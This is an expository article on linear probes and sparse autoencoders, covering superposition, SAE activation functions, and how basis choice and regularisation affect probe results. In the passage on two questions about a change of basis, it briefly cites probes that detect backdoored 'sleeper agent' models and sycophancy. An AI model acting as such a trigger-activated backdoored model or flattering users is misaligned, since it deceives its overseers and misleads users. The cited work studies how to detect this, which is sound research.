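# Sparse autoencoder features as a basis for probing, and whether the choice of basis changes the result

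## Probes, features and what a basis is

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to test whether that activity carries some piece of information. For example, they might probe a language model for whether a text is in French or whether a request is harmful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, count probes among the field's most widely used tools. Since about 2023, researchers have also had a new way to describe the activity, using a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the activity as a few active items out of many thousands, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable property. A probe can use either the raw activity or this new description, and much recent research concerns whether that choice changes what the probe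 finds.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, x. The length of x is the dimension of the activation space, typically in the thousands for current models.

The simplest probe computes one score from the vector x, score = w·x + b. It multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b. The usual way to find w and b is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and looks for the values that give the true labels of the training examples the highest probability. The network's own weights stay fixed while the probe is trained.

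Linear probes in this sense go back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared them to thermometers placed at many points of a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the sixteenth. Later layers cannot add information about the image, because each is computed from the layer before, but they put the information in a format that a linear probe can use more easily. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes contain more information, but only the photograph would help a person near the lion. Similarly, a linear probe measures how accessible a property is to a weighted sum, not how much information the layer contains.

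A small example shows how researchers score a probe. One of the tasks that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, use is to tell from the activation at the last token of an athlete's name whether the athlete plays basketball. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activation had only two entries and that training had produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. Here are four athletes who did not appear in the training data:

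| Athlete | x₁ | x₂ | Basketball? | Score 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.0 | yes | 2.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.0 | yes | 1.0 |
| C | 2.0 | 4.0 | no | −1.0 |
| D | 1.6 | 0.7 | no | 1.5 |

If a positive score counts as a yes, the probe is right about A, B and C and wrong about D, so its accuracy is 75%. But accuracy depends on the cut-off. Raising b by 2 would make all four scores positive and reduce accuracy to 50%, even though the ranking of the athletes would stay the same. Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the ROC curve, also written AUROC), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Here the probe correctly orders three of the four pairs of a basketball player and a non-player (B comes out below D), so the AUC is 0.75 whatever the value of b. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

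A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred training labels by chance, so researchers report its performance on a test set of examples it wasn't trained on. Kantamneni and colleagues use at least 100 test examples for each task, and 1,945 on average.

### A basis is a choice of coordinates

The columns x₁ and x₂ are coordinates, which depend on a choice of axes, called a basis. A basis has as many directions as the space has dimensions, and every vector can be written as a weighted sum of those directions in exactly one way. The default basis has one axis for each neuron, which is a single unit of the layer whose value is one entry of x.

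Other axes can describe the same points equally well. Take u = 2x₁ − x₂ and v = x₁ + 2x₂ as new coordinates for the athletes. Athlete A's coordinates change from (3, 3) to (3, 9), although nothing about A has changed. The probe becomes u − 1 and gives the same four scores, but its weights are different. In the old coordinates, x₁ and x₂ each have an AUC of 0.5 on their own, so the probe needs both. In the new coordinates, it needs only u. Someone reading the weights would conclude from the old coordinates that the network spreads the property over two units, and from the new ones that a single unit represents it.

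Whether the neuron basis is more than a convention depends on the part of the network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes a thought experiment in which we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix M and apply its inverse M⁻¹ to the weights that read them. The model behaves identically but has different coordinates, so nothing distinguishes the original axes. The paper calls such a basis non-privileged. Its examples include the residual stream of a transformer (the design behind current language models), which is the running sum to which each layer adds its output. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the two parts of each transformer layer, is different because it applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, such as one that sets negative values to zero. M and its inverse then no longer cancel, so the axes are special and features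 have some reason to align with them.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of units that account for its choice between singular and plural verbs. They needed about a hundred times as many units when they used the coordinates of the MLP's output as when they used the neurons inside it. With a better method of ranking units, some 200 inner neurons reproduced the behaviour almost completely, matching the features of a sparse autoencoder. Writers in this literature often assume that neurons are unreadable, so it matters whether they mean the MLP's output coordinates or its inner neurons.

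### Why single neurons are often hard to read

Even neurons on privileged axes are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on the second word of "prime factors", on "International Coven", and on many other phrases. In a run over 10 billion tokens, sixteen of its twenty strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who looked only at those twenty would have concluded that the neuron detects one German word stem.

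Directions in activation space may be a better unit than neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and under the linear representation hypothesis each feature corresponds to a direction. An activation is then approximately a weighted sum, x ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where φᵢ is the direction of feature i and αᵢ measures how strongly the feature is present in this input. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, from a weak one, which covers some. The success of linear probes supports the weak version, as does the finding that adding a direction to the activations can predictably change a model's behaviour. The strong version now has many counterexamples, including features that occupy several dimensions.

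Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that linear probes can work on a deep nonlinear network because of the transformer's architecture. Parts of a transformer, including its output layer, read the residual stream through linear maps, so any property they can pick up must lie in a fixed subspace. To test this, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded. This is only one toy task, but it shows that when a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a weighted sum mostly misses.

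### Superposition

The linear picture does not determine how many features there are. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with d. A network could use these directions for its features, though the features would interfere with one another somewhat.

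Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a very small network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so when one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along its neighbour's direction gives cos 72° ≈ 0.31 even if the neighbour is absent. A nonlinear function can filter out such small false readings, and they do little harm as long as features seldom occur together, which is why the network kept more features when they were rarer.

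If large models represent features in superposition, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable, and no basis in the strict sense can give every feature its own axis, since there are more features than axes. Sparse autoencoders therefore use more directions than dimensions. Superposition may also limit what a linear probe can read. But Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. They cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

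### Sparse probing

An ordinary probe has a weight for every coordinate, so its success shows that a property is readable somewhere in the layer. Gurnee and colleagues restricted the probe to at most k neurons and varied k from 256 down to 1, which tests how concentrated the property is in the neuron basis. The result can be different in another basis. In the athletes example, the best single neuron did no better than chance, while a single coordinate of the other basis did as well as the full probe.

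Choosing the k neurons is hard because the number of possible subsets is enormous. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. For small k, they then found a provably optimal subset. For larger k, they retrained the probe repeatedly and discarded the neurons with the smallest weights each time. They worked inside the MLPs, where the axes are privileged, and tested over 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

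In early layers, the researchers found three neurons that each fire on "social security" and also on much else. None of them identifies the phrase alone, but their sum separates it almost perfectly from everything else. In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to one thing, such as French text. Fixing a French neuron at zero in the smallest model raised its prediction loss on French by 8% and barely affected its loss on other languages. In the largest model, the loss on French rose by only 0.2%.

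Sparse probing measures how concentrated a feature is in a few neurons, but doesn't show why. Gurnee and colleagues warn against inferring superposition when a probe fails with one neuron and succeeds with three. A model might represent "living female soccer player" with three neurons that each respond to only one feature, living, female or soccer, and the probe would give the same result.

### What a high score can hide

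In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave an early warning that a probe's accuracy can reflect the probe's own ability to learn. They studied part-of-speech tagging on the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept it the same in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. They called the gap between real and control accuracy the probe's selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes are nearly equal on the real task, but the second could have learned almost all of it by memorising.

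Their comparison of layers bears even more directly on the choice of a basis. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may make the identity of the word easier to recover. A 0.6-point difference in accuracy between two representations is therefore weak evidence about which encodes grammar better.

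Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that also counts the effort of extracting the property, so a simple probe rates higher than a complicated one with the same accuracy. Control tasks are still used, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports selectivity as a difference in AUC, with labels shuffled among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning because position alone might have revealed the answer. The difference averaged 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. A probe's performance reflects both the representation and the observer fitted to it (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026, *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*), and a new basis changes the input to that observer.

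### Two questions about a change of basis

The choice of basis could change a probe's accuracy on held-out data without changing what the probe shows about the network, or vice versa.

Accuracy is enough when a probe serves only as an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. A linear probe picked out the triggered cases with an AUC above 0.99, and it can serve as an alarm without any account of how the model represents the trigger. A claim about the network itself needs more evidence, because a probe can decode information that later layers may not use. Researchers can test for use by intervening, for example by subtracting from x its component along the probe's direction, (x·w/‖w‖²)w, and checking whether the model's output changes. Even then, an unchanged output proves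 little, since the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

A change of basis can make a probe less accurate but easier to inspect. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) compares probes for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in two Gemma-2 models. The probe on sparse autoencoder activations was less accurate than the one on raw activations, but its weight was concentrated on a handful of units, while the raw-activation probe had thousands of small weights and no outliers. This makes the sparse autoencoder probe easier to inspect, but it doesn't show that the model relies on those units.

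A basis can also lack a single unit for a property that a linear probe predicts well. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studies a physics network with 256-dimensional activations. A linear probe predicted errors in a particle's reconstructed direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single unit of the sparse autoencoder passed the study's validation tests for the same property.

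## How a sparse autoencoder produces an overcomplete basis

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from a network's unlabeled activations. The underlying problem, dictionary learning, is older than language models. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, applied it to vision. They described natural images as weighted sums of patterns, with only a few in use at a time, and argued that such a code could account for how simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond. They were especially interested in overcomplete codes, which have more patterns than the images have effective dimensions.

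For a language model, dictionary learning means writing each activation as x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ. The directions d₁ to dₙ form the dictionary, which is the same for every input. The weights z₁ to zₙ are the code for one input, and most should be zero. Researchers hope the dictionary contains a close match for each of the network's own feature directions.

### Many codes for one activation

The three unit vectors d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2) and d₃ = (−½, −√3/2) lie 120° apart in a plane. They add up to zero, so adding the same number to all three weights doesn't change the vector they produce. The weights (1, 0, 0) produce the point (1, 0), but so do (2, 1, 1), (0, −1, −1) and infinitely many others. In general, when n directions span a space of d dimensions, n − d of the weights for a given vector can be chosen freely. With 4,096 directions spanning a space of 512 dimensions, 3,584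 weights are free. A true basis leaves none free, so "overcomplete basis" is a loose term.

Sparsity selects among these codes. The only code for (1, 0) with a single non-zero weight is (1, 0, 0). But the sparsest code isn't always the intended one. Since d₁ + d₂ equals −d₃, the sparsest code for that sum is (0, 0, −1). The intended code, (1, 1, 0), is the sparsest only if the SAE forbids negative weights, as most do. Without negative weights, however, an SAE needs two dictionary entries to represent a direction and its opposite. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites earlier findings that trained dictionaries often contain such pairs of nearly opposite directions.

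Nelson and colleagues also prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still assign different codes to the same inputs. The restricted isometry property is a known safeguard against this. It requires ‖Dz‖² to be close to ‖z‖² for every code z with at most k active weights, where D is the matrix whose columns are the directions. This means that any k directions must be nearly at right angles to each other. The three directions above are far from meeting this condition, since the code (1, 1, 0) has squared length 2 but produces a vector with squared length 1.

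Even when a unique sparsest code exists, finding it is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Classical algorithms therefore solve an easier version of the problem or pick directions greedily, one input at a time. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried several of them but chose an SAE instead, partly because it can process billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder resembles one of the network's own MLP layers. This second reason is based on a similarity in design rather than on a test.

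### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE replaces the search for a code with one pass through a small network:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder first subtracts a learned offset, b_dec, from the activation x. It then multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc, which has one row for each latent, and adds the constants b_enc. Each row thus computes a weighted sum plus a constant, as a linear probe does. The activation function σ sets most of these values to zero, which gives the code z. The decoder multiplies each latent's value in z by that latent's direction, which is a column of W_dec. It then adds up the results and adds b_dec back to give x̂, the reconstruction of x.

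In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), the decoder matrix is the transpose of the encoder matrix, so each latent detects and writes the same direction. Most later SAEs learn the two matrices separately.

Training adjusts the matrices and constants to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z),

where S(z) measures how far the code is from sparse and λ sets how much that counts. The original choice for S is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the code. On its own, this penalty has a loophole. Halving a latent's value and doubling the length of its direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. Bricken and colleagues closed it by fixing the length of every direction at 1.

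The loss does not depend on how later layers use x, so a latent is a direction that helps reconstruct activations sparsely, whether or not the network uses it.

An SAE's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents that are active (non-zero) on one input. For a fixed width and training method, a lower L0 usually means a worse reconstruction.

### Reconstruction error

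An encoder can fail even when the dictionary is perfect, as the three directions show. Suppose the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec are both d₁, d₂ and d₃, the offsets are zero, and σ is ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

| Input x | Readings before ReLU | Code z | Reconstruction x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ = (1, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| d₁ + d₂ = (½, √3/2) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) | (¼, √3/4) |

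The autoencoder reconstructs the single direction exactly, but it reconstructs the sum at half its length. The squared error for the sum is ¼, while the input has a squared length of 1. The dictionary could reconstruct the sum exactly from the code (1, 1, 0), but the encoder doesn't produce that code because it computes each latent separately. The dot product of d₁ and d₂ is −½, so each feature in the sum lowers the other's latent from 1 to ½. If one feature is at most half as strong as the other, its latent is zero.

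Adding a constant to the encoder doesn't solve the problem. Adding ½ to every reading gives the correct code for the sum but makes the code for d₁ alone (1.5, 0, 0), which is too large. Nelson and colleagues list the simple encoder as one reason SAEs may miss the solutions of the sparse coding problem. They cite 2010 work by Gregor and LeCun, who used a specialised recurrent network to predict sparse codes, even though the dictionary was known and correct codes were available for training.

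The L1 penalty also introduces an error called shrinkage. If a latent's feature is present at strength a, the value of z that minimises (a − z)² + λz is a − λ/2. The latent's value is therefore too small by λ/2, however strong the feature is.

The reconstruction error is substantial in real models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes three SAEs trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It reports that their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained.

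How serious an SAE's reconstruction error looks depends on how it is measured. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced activations inside GPT-4 with an SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. On a common scale, where 0% is the result of setting the activations to zero and 100% is the result of leaving them unchanged, the SAE scored 98.2%. But the modified model predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's training compute. Setting the activations to zero harms prediction so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this scale.

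A small reconstruction error doesn't prove a dictionary is good. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited width could give every possible activation its own latent. It would reconstruct perfectly with one active latent per input, but we would learn nothing from it about the structure of the activations.

### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU

Much of the work on SAE design since 2023 concerns the choice of σ. Suppose that four latents have the readings 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5, and that the 0.3 is only interference from other features. ReLU removes the −0.5 but keeps the 0.3. Lowering all four readings by 0.3 would remove the false one, but it would also reduce the true ones to 1.7 and 0.6. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the weakness of ReLU, in which the same constant affects both whether a feature counts as present and how strong its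 reading is.

TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the code is (2.0, 0.9, 0, 0). Since σ now enforces sparsity, the loss doesn't need an L1 penalty and so avoids the shrinkage it causes. The researcher can also choose L0 directly instead of tuning λ to reach it. In Gao and colleagues' tests, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same L0, and its advantage grew with width.

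With TopK, a latent's value can drop to zero because other latents have larger values, so each coordinate that a probe receives depends on all the others. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained a TopK SAE with k = 64 on activations from GPT-4o, but before fitting any probes, it replaced TopK with a single threshold for all latents, set to keep the average number of active latents per token the same.

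That replacement is a simple case of JumpReLU. In the version Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced, each latent has its own learned threshold. Readings below the threshold become zero and those above it keep their full value, so a threshold of 0.5 also gives (2.0, 0.9, 0, 0) in the example. The penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their values, which again avoids shrinkage.

Such a count is hard to train on because moving a threshold slightly usually leaves it unchanged, so the gradient, which the training procedure uses to adjust the threshold, is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a substitute gradient that is non-zero only when a reading falls in a narrow window around the threshold, and they show that this estimates the gradient of the average loss. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at every L0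 they tested. Both methods produced some latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens and tend to be hard to interpret, but in an SAE of width 131,000 these made up less than 0.06% of latents.

TopK also gives every token the same number of active latents, although some tokens carry more information than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so k becomes an average. In the paper's SAEs, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch limit, so a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens in its batch. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this method for every SAE in its experiments.

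### Matryoshka SAEs

A wider SAE can represent more features, but it also gives training more ways to reduce the number of active latents. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so a faithful code for a comma would use two latents, "punctuation" and "comma". If the comma latent's direction already includes the punctuation direction, that latent alone gives an equally good reconstruction with a lower L0. Training therefore tends to produce a punctuation latent that does not activate on commas, which is called feature absorption. In feature splitting, the general latent disappears and only the specific ones remain.

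*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because another latent fired on that name instead. Someone who looked only at the female-words latent would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name. A probe with only that latent as its input would also miss "Lily", but a probe with several latents could include the one that fires on it.

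A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, changes the loss. The latents have a fixed order, and the training procedure chooses several cut-offs m. For each cut-off, the first m latents must reconstruct x without help from the rest:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. (The full loss has an extra term that keeps latents from falling out of use.) The earliest latents have to cover every input by themselves, so they come to represent general features. A punctuation latent in the first group can't leave commas to a comma latent further down the order, because that latent is missing from the smaller reconstructions.

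Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known features arranged in a tree, where a specific feature appeared only together with its parent. When one of the specific features was present, the parent's latent was inactive in an ordinary SAE but stayed active in the Matryoshka SAE. The drawback is a somewhat larger reconstruction error. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs were the best or close to the best at sparse probing on SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs, but that the design doesn't fully solve the problems it addresses.

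### From 512 latents to 34 million

Working independently, Cunningham et al. published their SAEs in September 2023 and Bricken et al. published theirs in October. Both groups studied small models. Cunningham et al. mainly used two Pythia models, whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Bricken et al. used a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors.

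It was unclear whether the method would work on a large commercial model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. Dead latents, which never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, made up 2% of the smallest SAE, 35% of the mid-sized one and 65% of the largest, which therefore had only about 12 million working latents.

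A month later, Gao and colleagues described an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4, of which only 7% were dead. That left about 15 million live latents, more than in the larger SAE for Claude. They credit the low share of dead latents to initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Width alone can therefore be a misleading measure of how many directions a dictionary offers.

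Because training is expensive, many researchers use SAEs that others have released. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs from two public suites released in 2024. Gemma Scope has JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope has TopK SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The website Neuronpedia publishes descriptions of what many public latents respond to. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can have different latents, so the basis depends on which suite a researcher uses.

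### Training a probe on the latents

An SAE probe needs only the encoder. Kantamneni and colleagues run the language model on each labelled prompt, take the activation at the last token, and encode it. This gives each prompt one number per latent, most of them zero. Their SAEs have up to a million latents and their training sets have at most 1,024 prompts, so a probe on all the latents would have far more weights than training examples. They therefore select latents before fitting the probe, also because they expected a few latents to be enough for most concepts.

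As Gurnee and colleagues did with neurons, they score each latent i by the difference between its class means on the training prompts:

gᵢ = |mean of zᵢ over positive examples − mean of zᵢ over negative examples|.

They keep the k latents with the largest differences and fit a logistic regression to them. An L1 penalty on the regression weights pushes those of unhelpful latents to exactly zero. This penalty is separate from the one in the SAE's loss. They try ten penalty strengths and choose the one with the best validation AUC. They use k = 16 for probes that a person can easily inspect and k = 128 for better performance.

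The selection step is crude because it ranks latents by the difference in their class means without adjusting for scale. For example, one latent might have the value 10 on 60% of the positive examples and 40% of the negative ones, and be zero otherwise. Its class means are 6 and 4, so the difference is 2, although its AUC is only 0.6. Another latent might have the value 1 on every positive example and 0 on every negative one. It separates the classes perfectly, but its difference is only 1, so with k = 1 the worse latent would be selected. A larger k makes it more likely that the better one is included, which is one reason to be cautious about results from probes with very few latents.

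Gao and colleagues skip the ranking and fit a separate one-latent probe to every latent in the SAE, using the values before σ sets any of them to zero, then keep the best probe. Bricken and colleagues (2024) take each latent's highest value over all the tokens of a prompt instead of its value at the last token. This can detect a property that appears in the middle of a text, but it also gives the probe information from more tokens than a last-token probe gets, so a fair comparison needs a raw-activation probe that can also use the whole prompt.

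## When a change of basis changes a linear probe

In the athletes example, the probe gave the same four scores in both coordinate systems. A strict change of basis always leaves a linear probe's scores the same, as long as training depends only on the scores. Many training procedures also depend on the size of the weights or on individual coordinates, and then the choice of basis can affect accuracy. An SAE also differs from a strict basis because it has more latents than dimensions and its encoder is nonlinear.

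### A linear probe with no penalty

Suppose we replace each activation x with x′ = Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, and change the weights to w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw. With the same constant b, the new score is

w′·x′ + b = wᵀA⁻¹Ax + b = w·x + b.

For the athletes, A has the rows (2, −1) and (1, 2), and the weights change from (2, −1) to (1, 0). Because A is invertible, every probe on x has a counterpart on x′ that gives every input the same score, and vice versa. Logistic regression without a penalty ranks probes only by their scores on the training examples, so it produces the same scores in both bases, and test accuracy and AUC don't change.

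This argument requires A to keep all the information. For example, principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most. Rewriting x in terms of all of them doesn't change the result, but keeping only the first 50 discards the other coordinates and can change it.

The argument also requires a unique best fit. If some probe separates the training examples perfectly, doubling its weights and constant raises the probability of the training labels, so there is no best probe. Perfect separation is always possible when the activations are linearly independent, which they usually are if there are fewer examples than dimensions. Kantamneni and colleagues have fewer training prompts than activation dimensions, so an unpenalised probe on their full activations would have this problem. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation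 invariant algorithms*, study noisy labels and Gaussian inputs. In that setting, the chance of perfect separation falls exponentially as examples are added, and without it a unique best fit exists if the examples span every dimension.

Without a unique best fit, the result depends on the training algorithm. If g is the gradient in the old coordinates, a gradient descent step of size η in the new coordinates x′ changes the equivalent old weights by −ηAᵀAg. For a rotation, AᵀA is the identity matrix, so gradient descent follows the same path in both bases and gives the same probe even if we stop it early. But stretching one coordinate by a factor of 10 makes the probe learn 100 times faster along it.

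Other optimisers also depend on the axes. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) analysed Adam and Adagrad, which adapt the step size for each weight separately. On a regression problem with one relevant coordinate, both optimisers followed paths that curved away from the sparse solution and fitted the noise before the signal.

### L2 penalties depend on scale

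Researchers usually add a penalty to the loss to keep the weights small. An L2 penalty is λ times the sum of the squared weights, ‖w‖². In the new basis, the same scores have the cost

‖w′‖² = wᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹w.

A rotation leaves the L2 penalty at ‖w‖², so the trade-off between fitting the labels and keeping the weights small is the same in both bases. Rescaling a coordinate changes this trade-off. If we halve the coordinate, its weight must double to keep the scores the same, which quadruples its penalty.

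Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give a formula for the size of this effect in ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty. When the coordinates are principal components, which are uncorrelated, the weight on each one is

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples. Take a coordinate with variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and let λ/n be 0.1. Its weight is 0.5/1.1 ≈ 0.45. If we halve the coordinate, its variance and covariance both become 0.25 and its weight becomes 0.25/0.35 ≈ 0.71. But each unit of the original coordinate is now only half a unit, so it adds 0.36 to the score instead of 0.45. Without the penalty, it would add 0.5 in both cases. The penalty thus shifts the probe away from directions with little variance, which can also affect whether the network uses the directions that the probe relies on.

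Tuning λ corrects for a change in overall scale, since halving every coordinate and dividing λ by four gives the original problem. It can't correct for uneven rescaling. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before training removes the effect of scale, but then rotating the basis can change the result, because the standard deviations depend on the choice of axes.

### L1 penalties and selection depend on the axes

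An L1 penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Take the score x₁ + x₂, whose weights are (1, 1), and rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, u₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2.

The score is now √2·u₁. Its L1 penalty falls from 2 to about 1.41, while its squared L2 penalty stays at 2. The probe now needs only one coordinate instead of two.

The same rotation increases the L1 norm of the weights for other properties. The score x₁ becomes (u₁ − u₂)/√2, which uses two coordinates instead of one and raises the norm from 1 to 1.41. In d dimensions, the norm for a given score can be up to √d times higher in one rotated basis than in another, a factor of 64 when d is 4,096. A basis therefore helps an L1 probe only with properties that can be expressed in few of its coordinates.

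The table shows whether the fitted probe gives the same scores after each kind of change, assuming each procedure has a unique solution.

| Training procedure | Reordering or sign flips | Rotation | Rescaling one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | same | same | same |
| L2 penalty | same | same | can differ |
| Equalise standard deviations, then L2 penalty | same | can differ | same |
| Keep top principal components, then no penalty | same | same | can differ |
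| L1 penalty | same | can differ | can differ |
| Keep the k coordinates with the largest difference in class means | same | can differ | can differ |

Kantamneni and colleagues train logistic regression with an L2 penalty on raw activations, with no penalty on the activations' principal components, and with an L1 penalty on selected SAE latents. These choices are sensible for each representation, but any gap between the SAE probe and the raw-activation probe combines the effect of the basis with the effect of the training procedure.

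### When a sparse basis saves training examples

The classical analysis of these differences is Ng (2004), *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*. Ng calls a learning algorithm rotationally invariant if rotating the training and test inputs together never changes its predictions. He proves that logistic regression with an L2 penalty has this property, and he lists the L1 version among the algorithms that lack it.

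Ng then considers problems in which only a few of the d coordinates matter. With an L1 penalty, the number of examples needed to learn well grows only with log d. For any rotationally invariant algorithm, there is a problem with a single relevant coordinate for which the number of examples needed is proportional to d. In his simulations with 100 training examples, L1 logistic regression still had a low error when only one of 1,000 coordinates mattered, while the error of the L2 version quickly approached 50%, the error rate of guessing, as coordinates were added. Warmuth and colleagues explain that such gaps arise because a rotationally invariant algorithm performs equally well on every rotated version of a problem, so it can't do better on the versions in which the answer is sparse.

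Sabato, Srebro and Tishby (2010) point out a gap in Ng's proof in *Tight Sample Complexity of Large-Margin Learning*. His lower bound assumes that rescaling the inputs doesn't matter, which is true only without a penalty. They prove a valid lower bound for learning with an L2 constraint. This bound is again proportional to d for some simple distributions, such as when the coordinates are independent and binary and one of them determines the label.

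Their more general result implies that an L2 probe can learn from few examples, even when the activation has thousands of entries, if the property lies along a high-variance direction. The result replaces d with an effective dimension, the smallest k for which the total variance outside the k highest-variance directions is at most γ²k. Here γ is the margin, the distance by which the probe has to separate the classes. In one of their examples, the first of 1,001 coordinates has variance 1,000 and each of the others has variance 0.001. At γ = 1, the effective dimension is 1. If the property instead depends on one of the small coordinates, whose standard deviation is about 0.03, the margin must be about that small, and at γ² = 0.001 the effective dimension rises to 501.

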